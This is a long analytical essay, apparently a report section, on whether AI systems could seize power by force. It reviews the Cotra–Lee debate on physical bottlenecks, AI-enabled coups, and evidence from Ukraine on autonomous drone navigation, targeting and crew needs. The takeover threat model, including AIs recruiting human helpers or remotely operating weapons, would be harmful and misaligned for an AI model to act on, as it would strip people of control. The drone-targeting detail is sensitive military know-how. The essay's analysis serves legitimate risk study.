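# Drones, Military Robots and Whether AI Could Take Over by Force

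## The argument that AI cannot take over without machines that fight

An AI takeover is the lasting loss of human control over society to AI systems that pursue aims of their own. Most of the debate concerns whether advanced AI systems would come to have such aims and whether people would notice in time. A more practical objection is that AI systems lack the means to take over by force. They are software, and they run on servers in buildings that people own, power and can switch off. Governments have soldiers, aircraft and police. To defeat them by force, an AI would need machines that fight, factories to make those machines and supplies to keep them running, and software by itself has none of these. If the objection is right, this physical bottleneck limits what an AI could do by force, however intelligent it is.

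People could argue about the physical bottleneck only in the abstract until the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both armies in that war now use machines for much of the work soldiers used to do, but both still need people for the rest.

### Why software might not be enough

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate the objection in detail in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about robots and self-driving cars, takes the sceptical side.

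Lee first argues that robots spread more slowly than software. A company can copy software in seconds, but every additional robot costs money to build and eventually breaks, and some need a regulator's permission to operate. His favourite example is Starship, whose wheeled delivery robots carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. When he went to see them six years before the debate, they worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't name a missing invention that would explain this; he suspects some mixture of unreliability, repair work and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, but the company needs years to expand its fleet. Once a humanoid prototype can do what a human body does, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to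 a billion cheap, repairable robots.

Repair worries Lee as much as numbers do. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out cannot replace a worker whose body lasts for decades and heals its own cuts. In an essay for his publication, Understanding AI, he listed jobs that few if any robots had the dexterity for, including two that every AI system depends on, fixing overhead power lines and replacing failing servers.

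Chipmaking also relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much depends on people who know which setting a particular machine needs. An AI that fought a war against humanity would be attacking the workforce and trade that supply its own chips, electricity and spare parts.

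In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, finds that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones, which need parts, factories, training and new supply chains as well as good code. Steckler cites an official of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to whom image-recognition software sped up targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised the rate to 5,000.

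Cotra disputes the timing more than the logic. Her concept of self-sufficient AI describes systems so integrated with mines, factories, chip plants and robots that they could keep growing if every human died. She calls this a late milestone, and one that AI systems would have to reach to carry out full human extinction, but she thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty. They disagree mostly about why today's humanoid robots are of so little use. Cotra leans toward blaming their control software, which is the fastest-moving part of the field. If she is right, existing robots could become useful soon after the software improves. If Lee is right, they will also need better hands and cheaper repairs.

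One weakness of the objection is that Lee's strongest points concern doing without people altogether, which a force would not have to do to seize power. It would have to win, and then last until it could replace whatever it still needed from people. It would not have to start with its own machines either. Holden Karnofsky argues in reply to the objection, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AIs could recruit human allies and operate robots and military equipment remotely. Lee grants that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of them and hopes they would refuse. Much of the objection's strength therefore depends on how many people a force needs, for which jobs, and whether they could stop it by refusing to work.

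### Takeovers and coups

Writers define AI takeover in slightly different ways. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that all of humanity could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a sceptical essay, uses "hostile takeover" and links it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which humans cannot prevent an AI from doing as it wishes. The definition used here is broader than Karnofsky's, since people could permanently lose control without being forcibly contained.

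They could also lose it without a battle. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page that accompanies a book on AI extinction risk, suggests that a superintelligent AI might need no robots, only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Armed force is one of several routes to a takeover, and a solid physical bottleneck would block only that one.

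In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation a coup used to need. Coups have often failed for lack of that cooperation. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in the centre of Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed in three days. Machines that obeyed would have removed that obstacle. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson, who co-wrote a report on such coups for the research group Forethought, distinguishes three types. In a military coup, plotters subvert existing forces. In "self-built hard power", a private group develops its own AI-controlled force. In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

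A takeover and a coup differ in who ends up in charge, but both raise the physical question of whether weapons can fight, and keep fighting, without the consent of many people. The coup is probably the easier case, because its leader has hands, a bank account and perhaps legal authority, and can give orders to staff who don't know what they are part of. A coup attempt could also lead to an AI takeover. In the discussion of the Forethought work under the post *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

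### Five functions of armed force

"Machines that fight" covers several jobs, and machines are much better at some than at others. Most drone footage shows finding and striking targets. Crewing and command is the work of pilots, launch teams and technicians, and of the officers who decide what the force should do. Holding territory means staying in a place, controlling who moves through it and making its inhabitants comply. A force must do this to rule a country, though not to raid one. Manufacturing replaces what the fighting uses up. Supply and repair keeps the machines working by bringing them power, ammunition and parts and fixing those that break.

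Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. According to Steckler, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of its war with Iran, using AI-assisted software to speed up targeting, but still struggled to achieve favourable strategic results.

The functions also fail at different speeds. Jamming can stop a strike at once, and a force whose pilots go home is in trouble the same day. Neglected repairs take days or weeks to have an effect. A force with no factories can fight until its stocks run out, which may not take long. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 8,836 Russian one-way attack drones on 2 December 2026 alone, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026). At that rate, a stockpile of a million would be gone in under four months. A short coup in one capital might end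 before stocks ran out, but a takeover has to last, so it would reach that limit.

### Kinds of drone and grades of human control

Drones matter to this question because they are the fighting machines that armies use in the largest numbers. An FPV (first-person view) drone is small and cheap, and its pilot sees through its camera and usually destroys it in the attack. Its weakness is the radio link, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use electronic warfare, which jams or falsifies the radio and satellite signals that drones need for control and navigation. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes one such system, a large antenna near the Belarusian border that helps keep Russian drones away from Kyiv.

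A fiber-optic drone is an FPV drone connected to its pilot by a thin cable, so it has no radio link to jam. According to Steckler, these drones make up a growing share of those used in Ukraine. Their spread weakens the case that jamming will push armies straight toward autonomy, because the cable gets around jamming by strengthening the pilot's connection to the drone.

Long-range attack drones, such as the Russian Geran, which derives from the Iranian Shahed, fly hundreds of kilometers one way to their targets, and the newer ones have jet engines. Interceptor drones hunt other drones, and soldiers steer at least some of them by hand. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) opens with a September 2026 photograph of a Ukrainian soldier remotely controlling an interceptor. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will remove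 humans from targeting completely.

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually distinguish three grades of human control. With a human "in the loop", the weapon strikes only after a person approves that strike. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody is involved after launch.

The grades are less clear in practice. Many drones now have terminal guidance, software that steers them through the last part of the flight even if the radio link fails, but a person has already chosen the target, so the human is still in the loop. A long-range drone that flies to fixed coordinates has nobody controlling it after launch, but a person picked those coordinates. A self-targeting drone is different because its software chooses what to strike after launch, within an area or category that people have set.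 Human approval can also become cursory. At five thousand targets a day, or one every seventeen seconds around the clock, even a large staff has little time to review each one.

The grades of autonomy matter for a takeover or a coup because they determine who can refuse. A force that requires human approval for every strike needs someone willing to give it each time, while one that people can merely interrupt needs only that nobody does. A fully self-targeting force would need no consent at the moment of attack, although somebody or something would still have to arm and launch it.

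### From hobby drones to millions a year

In February 2022 Ukraine's best-known armed drones were a small fleet of Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, reusable aircraft about the size of a light plane. For scouting, units flew Chinese hobby quadcopters, many of them bought by volunteers. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2026) credits engineers, entrepreneurs and model-aircraft builders with starting the Ukrainian drone effort. Russia began launching Iranian Shaheds in September 2022 and later made its own version. FPV drones spread along the front during 2023, and that December President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. In 2024 Ukraine set up a separate branch of its military for uncrewed systems, and Russian units began to use fiber-optic drones in large numbers. Both countries now make millions of drones a year. A Ukrainian serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could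 produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) says his country plans to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone in 2026.

Drones have drastically changed the fighting, though the best-known numbers come from one of the belligerents. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported in September that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to drones and called for an "Army of Robots". The share of casualties is lower. Ukrainian figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) attribute to drones 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September, about 70%. The Defence Ministry says that it has video of each drone casualty it counts, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives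 them a reason to overstate their hits.

Russia still sends people on foot to take ground, even with millions of drones in use. A Ukrainian military spokesman said Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults in a "kill zone" that reaches 20 kilometers. To survive there, assault groups that could number in the dozens early in the war have shrunk, often to a few men. *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports, citing a Ukrainian brigade near the eastern town of Lyman, that Russian soldiers were trying to infiltrate in groups of two to four.

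Russia is taking very little territory. Its forces gained just under 20 square kilometers in November 2026, according to an AFP analysis in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, and have averaged about 10.5 a month since May. In 2024 and 2025 they were seizing hundreds a month. They hold about 19% of Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that maps the front daily, concluded on 1 November that Russia had lost the initiative in the theater as a whole, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

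Diplomacy has moved no faster. CBS News' *Russia says Ukraine must make "necessary decisions" to end war* (2026) reported that Moscow appeared to be keeping its maximalist demands when the US envoy Steve Witkoff met Vladimir Putin in October. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that the parties had set no date for the next round by 4 December.

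Russia has meanwhile put more of its effort into the air. Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, recorded three consecutive daytime strikes in an intensifying campaign against Kyiv and other cities. Drones are more effective at night, but analysts cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief* say the daytime raids help train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. She reports that the drones that hit Kyiv on 2 December used an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. As recently as August, Steckler had written that every uncrewed system still required at least one human pilot. The two accounts may not conflict. "Autonomous guidance" can mean only navigating without satellites, and the existence of designs that can select their own targets does not prove that any of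 the drones over Kyiv did so.

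## How drones navigate, choose targets and strike without a pilot

An attack drone has to reach the right area, detect and identify objects, choose a target and hit it. Engineers have automated some of these steps faster than others. In most drones a person still does at least one of them, usually choosing the target, which is also the step at which someone can refuse to attack.

Jamming has driven much of this development. An enemy can jam the signals a drone receives from satellites or its pilot, so both armies have moved work onto the onboard computer, a small processor that runs the drone's vision and steering software.

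### Navigation without satellites

Most drones can find their position from satellites such as those of the American GPS system. The signals are so weak when they reach the ground that even a modest transmitter can jam or fake them. Russian jammers cover a strip about 60 kilometers wide along the border, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that drew on dozens of interviews with officers and drone makers. Ukrainian long-range drones must cross that strip to reach anything inside Russia.

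A drone can navigate without satellites for a while by tracking its own movement. Sensors measure its turns and acceleration, and software uses these measurements to estimate how far it has flown and in which direction. Errors in the estimate accumulate. If it drifted by 2% of the distance flown, the drone would be a kilometer off after 50 kilometers and 20 kilometers off after a thousand. The drone therefore needs an outside check on its position, which a camera can provide. Software compares the camera's view with satellite and terrain images of the route, loaded before launch, and corrects the estimate wherever the two match.

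American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, which presents a November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group. Steckler notes that American weapons also had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance long before modern AI. He thinks the biggest change is how many drones now have these functions and how little they cost.

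Camera navigation works poorly in bad visibility and over ground that has changed since the satellite passed. According to Steckler, image matching works best on aircraft that fly high, because satellite pictures show the ground from above, and an FPV drone flying close to the treetops has no comparable library of pictures to match. Software can also measure movement by tracking how the scenery shifts from one video frame to the next. Engineers at Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that their version at first worked only below 30 meters, because from higher up the camera picked out too few distinct features. They later raised the limit to 300 meters.

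Software now does most of the steering along a drone's route, but people still plan the route. CSIS interviewed an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly accounted for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. For each mission he received a 15-to-20-page minute-by-minute plan written by analysts he did not know. Such a route can have more than 1,000 waypoints. The Lyutyi flew parts of it by itself, but a person steered most of the final approach, even to a target 1,250 kilometers away. CSIS's Ukrainian sources would not explain how the control link worked at that distance. Planning takes skill, but it is desk work, so it is a weaker obstacle to a force without people than manual jobs are.

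### Recognising objects

Over the target area, software looks for anything in the camera image that stands out from the background, classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a building, and tracks it. Developers train the software on thousands of labelled pictures. One Ukrainian module, made by the company ZIR, has categories for infantry, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, tanks, and civilian cars and minivans.

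CSIS reported that the range at which such software could recognise a target had grown from about 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and up to two kilometers in good conditions. Ukrainian developers achieve this on cheap computers by training separate small models for particular cameras, altitudes and types of target.

Software that recognizes targets on board the drone also avoids the problems of a bad video link, because it works directly from the camera's picture. A pilot may see the battlefield two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 meters. The pilot's picture can also be blurred, since units have lowered their video resolution to make the transmission harder to detect.

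Steckler reports that the best detection models that can run on small portable computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Test results from a data center therefore overstate what a cheap drone can do, although the figure compares models and does not mean that a drone misses 30% more tanks. Steckler adds that progress in the type of model usually fitted to drones has generally levelled off on the leading benchmarks.

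A drone can recognise a truck without anyone watching, but people do a lot of work beforehand. Volunteers and private companies labelled footage for the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's collection of training images, following written standards on resolution, season and other details. The ministry also keeps a separate set of difficult pictures, such as tanks hidden in bushes or under nets, to test whether a model has learned to recognise a tank. When the Russians use a new disguise, someone has to collect new footage and retrain the models.

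### Choosing the target

In most drones, software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, makes guidance modules for FPV drones and demonstrated one to CSIS. The pilot spots a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck, and the onboard software flies the drone the rest of the way. The person's part in the attack can therefore be as little as a few seconds and the flip of a switch, but the drone does not attack without it.

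Ukrainian rules require that step. Defence company representatives said at a press event in a Ukrainian embassy that the authorities currently bar AI from the final stage of an attack, according to the Lithuanian news report *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (Lrytas, June 2026). The companies are negotiating over whether to relax the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment said that his unit's systems can lock on to targets and fly the last meters by themselves, but that the unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator, according to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

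Jamming puts the most pressure on this rule, because a person can approve a target only while the link works. Terminal guidance needs the link to last until the target is in view. If a stronger jammer or a hill between the drone and its pilot cuts the signal earlier, nobody can approve the target. A fiber-optic cable solves that near the front, but not for a drone that flies hundreds of kilometers. For such a drone, the remaining option is to let the software choose the target.

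People still set the area and the category of target before launch, so how much they leave to the software varies. A drone limited to tanks in a single field has little to decide, while one with the same software that may strike any truck in a district makes nearly all the decisions that matter to the people there.

### Terminal guidance and the hit rates

Once the target is selected, the software tracks its image, corrects for wind and movement, and flies the drone into it. One of the most widely used systems, VGI-9, can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h, according to manufacturers interviewed by CSIS. If the radio link still works, the pilot can steer the drone toward a more vulnerable part of the vehicle. Many of the jammers that protect individual vehicles and positions reach only 200 to 300 meters, so a drone that locks on from a kilometer away no longer needs the signal when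 it comes within their range. Long-range attacks also use AI guidance as a backup. Ukraine's Security Service said that drones in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian airbases, would switch to AI guidance along a planned route if they lost their signal, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

Autonomous navigation, which includes the guided final approach, seems to make strikes much more likely to succeed. People CSIS interviewed put the success rate at around 10 to 20% for ordinary drones and around 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. At those rates, an army that wanted 1,000 drones to reach their targets would have to launch 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary drones, or about 1,250 to 1,430 with autonomous navigation. CSIS concludes cautiously that a strike becomes three to four times as likely to succeed, though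 its ranges imply 3.5 to eight times. The interviewees also said that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

These figures need some caution because they are estimates from interviews, including some with firms that sell the modules, rather than counts from trials. CSIS says, though, that people in several military organisations and companies agreed on them. The figures also date from early 2025, and both sides have had well over a year since then to improve their defences. Interviewees put the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50%, or 2,000 to 3,300 launches for 1,000 arrivals, so guidance software helps a good pilot far less than a beginner.

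A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it. Ukrainian units told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the point they aimed at, so a tank will probably be hit, though perhaps not where its armour is thin. Steckler's August 2026 paper repeats the CSIS figures with the same warning about precision.

Guidance is cheap enough that the uncertainty about its benefit hardly affects the case for buying it. Steckler says The Fourth Law supplies its modules at $300 per drone, up from the $50 to $100 that CSIS had reported. If a plain drone costs $500 and the module achieves only the smallest gain in the CSIS ranges, from 20% of drones reaching their targets to 70%, then 1,000 arrivals would cost $2.5 million without guidance and about $1.14 million with it. At those rates, the module would pay for itself on any drone that costs more than about $120.

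Armies were slow to adopt AI guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds, so about one in 200 had the software. By August 2026, Steckler writes, many FPV drones had some AI on board, although most were still only as effective as their pilots. Learning to use the guidance takes between half an hour and a day, CSIS found, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. A small group short of skilled pilots, as coup plotters might be, would gain more from the guidance than a professional army does.

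The Fourth Law's staff told CSIS that they plan to automate the pilot's work in five stages: guidance onto the target, automatic release of a bomb so that the drone can return, automatic choice of targets, navigation without satellites, and automatic takeoff and landing. When CSIS published its study, only the first was in regular use. With all five in place, a person would launch the drone, mark a point on a map and wait for it to come back.

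### Evidence for drones that choose their own targets

In March 2025 CSIS said that autonomy, which the American military defines as the ability to pursue a goal independently in unpredictable conditions, was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. A few weeks later Ukrainian specialists began examining a Russian drone that seemed to have this ability.

Russia's V2U is a small winged drone that appeared along the front in spring 2025. It can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and attack without any link to an operator, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. Its computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial module. Ukrainian intelligence judged that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in mid-May 2025 that Russia was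 using as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the software in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

At that pace Russia would use 11,000 to 18,000 of them in a year, a tiny share of the millions of drones that each side makes. Wreckage can show what a V2U had on board, but not whether it found its own target or flew to a place that someone had marked beforehand. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The paper classed drones with machine vision as not fully AI-enabled because they could not distinguish targets without people.

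Ukraine may have tried the same thing earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had sent out ten self-targeting quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years before. They flew three to five kilometers toward the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator, so nobody could watch the attacks. The unit later sent piloted drones to check the results, and their pilots found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

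His account is weak evidence. Kokhanovskyi was not there, the unit is unnamed, and no footage of the attack exists. The area was heavily shelled, so something else could have killed the soldiers. He also sells drones and wants the rules relaxed for an automatic interceptor he is developing. If the story is true, the test shows that a small unit could do this with ordinary quadcopters some years ago, but not that the method worked well. Journalists at Ars Technica pointed out that nobody knows how the ten drones compared with piloted ones, and that sending them to attack whatever they find risks killing friendly troops or civilians, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*.

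#### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded by a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Seven weeks later The New York Times published an investigation that relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), published by the independent Russian news outlet, summarises their reasoning.

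The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged model, and it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found that the recovered drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data on the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer was not encrypted. Experts who read it found terrain images that could keep the drone on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. They believe an operator sent the drone toward the gas station and the software then picked an object there, probably a propane tank.

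The missing antenna and radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone, but that would also be true of a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The terrain images show how it navigated. Only the code bears on whether software chose the target, and outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian experts for what it contains. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, but photographs cannot show what software it runs. The newspaper's reporters photographed modules in two other Russian drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article.

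Ukrainian officials have a motive to present Russian weapons as reckless, but they may still be right. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and its officials say Russia has been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

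Accounts differ on how much the software decided. Meduza and The Insider report that people chose the gas station and the software chose a target there. *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says the operator had programmed only an area. International Business Times says an AI system "operating entirely on its own" guided the drone, but also that human operators sent it to the vicinity of the gas station. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar says the technology gives the weapon more independence but not full autonomy at every stage of an operation.

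If Meduza and The Insider are right, people decided to attack a gas station and software decided which part of it to hit. The drone therefore only just meets the definition of self-targeting, and the people who chose a civilian site are as morally responsible as they would be if they had used an ordinary drone. The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there, short of the tanks.

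#### Crimea and the long-range weapons

Ukraine has made a similar claim about its own drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in a statement published by The New York Times at the end of July that Ukraine's armed forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August, nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks. The claim seems to conflict with the ban on using AI in the final decision, which company representatives described in June. Ukraine may have relaxed the ban or exempted tests from it, or Fedorov may have meant software that selects a target and leaves a person to confirm it. Unlike in the Russian case, there is no wreckage to examine, so the claim is better evidence of what Ukraine wants to do than of what its drones have done.

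The most recent evidence concerns weapons that fly much further. Molfar's November 2026 study says Russia already uses drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing contact with an operator. The study is more cautious about weapons that search for and choose their own targets, attributing those claims to Ukrainian intelligence. In August, Ukrainian intelligence said it had found a Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The missile could be using the computer only for image matching, so its presence doesn't prove that the missile chooses its own targets.

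Some descriptions of drones claim more than the evidence supports. After Ukrainian air defences brought down a Russian drone called the MS001 near Sumy, Major General Vladyslav Klochkov wrote, "It doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks." The drone reportedly had a thermal camera, navigation resistant to false signals and equipment for coordinating with others in a swarm, but this hardware doesn't establish how it chose what to attack.

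### Does every drone still need a pilot?

Steckler claimed in August 2026, the same month as the Zaporizhzhia investigation, that no uncrewed system can yet do without a pilot. If a pilot is someone who steers the drone or approves its target in flight, the V2U and the Molniya are probably exceptions. A drone without an antenna can't receive instructions. There is no known exception if the word also covers the people who plan the mission, load the images, set the category of target and launch the drone. In each of these cases, people decided that there would be an attack and roughly where.

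Steckler's claim holds for the typical drone but, on the available evidence, not for every drone. Other analysts have moved toward the same view over eighteen months. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes Russia as moving gradually toward autonomous decisions, especially at the front. In the CSIS podcast episode *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, she discusses her reports and the claim that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, a possibility CSIS had ruled out a little over a year earlier.

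Most drones that armies use today still need a person to aim them, and that person can refuse. But the V2U and the Molniya are cheap machines with a commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. If software that chooses targets worked reliably, cost would not keep either army from putting it on far more drones. This part of the objection therefore depends mainly on how well the software works.

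### Why onboard software still fails

The first constraint on autonomy is weight. Every camera, battery and processor a drone carries reduces its range or payload, and the most capable software needs the most power. Developers are working on models that combine images with reasoning in language and could in principle judge a scene in context, for instance whether a tank still works or is already a wreck. Steckler found that these models remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that on a drone's computer they decide far too slowly for combat. Larger, more expensive drones can carry better equipment, but for now the small disposable ones that both armies use by the million cannot. Nvidia's small computers keep improving, so that may change.

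Clutter makes the task harder, and rain, dust, smoke and darkness all degrade a camera's picture. Thermal cameras and other sensors help, but each adds weight and draws power. Steckler compares drones with Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry bulky sensors and large batteries, drive only on roads the company has checked, and still need remote staff in the United States and the Philippines to help in difficult situations. Taxis have to meet a stricter safety standard than weapons do, which weakens the comparison, but drones also have to cope with enemies who try to deceive them.

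In a war, the enemy tries to fool these systems. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood copies of their weapons, dig fake bunkers, lay smokescreens and wear cloaks that hide body heat. In an American test, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's AI.

Software can sometimes see through a disguise that fools a person, because it doesn't tire and can pick up slight differences. CSIS lists this among software's advantages, but also calls decoys one of the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both can be true because software is good at spotting disguises included in its training pictures but may completely miss a new one. A pilot would be suspicious of a moving cardboard box even without having heard of soldiers hiding in one.

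Developers could fix more of this if they had more data. Waymo's latest dataset covers over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. No army has anything comparable for a battlefield it has not fought on yet. Ukraine and Russia have an advantage over most because they collect footage from the front every day, and Beskrestnov believed that Russia was sending out the V2U partly to collect it. The US military has struggled to use even the data it has. In 2024, an Army project manager said the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. New data does not always help. When researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often.

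The hardest judgement is telling friend from foe, and soldier from civilian. Both sides in this war use some of the same vehicles, and a man carrying a tool looks much like a man carrying a rifle. The share of targets the software gets wrong also depends on where people send it. Suppose it classifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time, and one vehicle in 20 in the search area is military. Among 1,000 vehicles, it would flag 47 or 48 of the 50 military ones and the same number of the 950 civilian ones, so half of its targets would be civilian. If instead 95% of the vehicles belonged to the enemy, as they might on an empty stretch of front, fewer than one in 300 of its targets would be civilian. Software that works acceptably in a kill zone could therefore cause a massacre in a city, where a coup would take place.

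General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in 2025 that AI was in use virtually everywhere but could make mistakes. The risk of such mistakes restrains an army that wants to obey the laws of war or avoid shooting its own soldiers. A coup leader would also have reasons to care, since killing bystanders could turn wavering units and the public against him. An AI system hostile to people in general would have fewer reasons to avoid mistakes. Its errors would waste drones, and it would mainly need to avoid hitting its own machines and the people it still depended on.

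## How many people a drone force needs

Software that steers a drone or picks its target does only part of the work. People still have to carry the drone to the front, arm it, launch it and find it something to attack. The crew ratio, the number of people a force needs for each drone in use, includes these people as well as the pilots. Any of them could refuse to work, and a force that needs thousands of them would be hard to raise in secret.

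### The jobs behind one flight

It takes a team to use an FPV drone. RSI Europe, a Lithuanian company that makes drones and trains crews, describes three core jobs. The pilot flies the drone through goggles and doesn't have to follow the wider battle. The navigator leads the team and receives targets from headquarters, and often watches a second video feed from a scouting drone to guide the pilot to a target the pilot never sees. The explosives engineer mounts the charge and checks the drone, and may have to leave cover to do it. If another drone relays the radio signal, a fourth person flies it and manages its batteries. A team that moves around also needs a driver.

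A separate crew of two or three flies the scouting drone, which finds targets and can film the result. That brings the total to five to eight people for one FPV drone, not counting the officers at headquarters who coordinate its strikes with artillery. Liudvikas Jaškūnas, an analyst at RSI Europe, says that until swarms mature, six drones need six full teams and extra coordination. His company sells training for such teams, but *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, in The Straits Times, gives a similar figure of up to six people to control and maintain even the smallest drone. RUSI, a British defence research institute, says older military drones can need up to 150 to 200 people each, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews.

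Pilots also take time to train. Ukrainian army courses last 39 days for a basic Chinese Mavic quadcopter and close to two months for an FPV drone, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. An officer in one drone battalion said the average pilot needs about three months of flying under veterans before he can do most missions alone.

Pilots no longer have to be near the front, where the Russians hunt them. *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet* describes a Ukrainian unit whose pilots fly heavy Vampire drones by satellite internet from hundreds of kilometers away. Remote control doesn't reduce the crew, because someone near the front still has to load the drone.

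### Launching 9,000 drones a day

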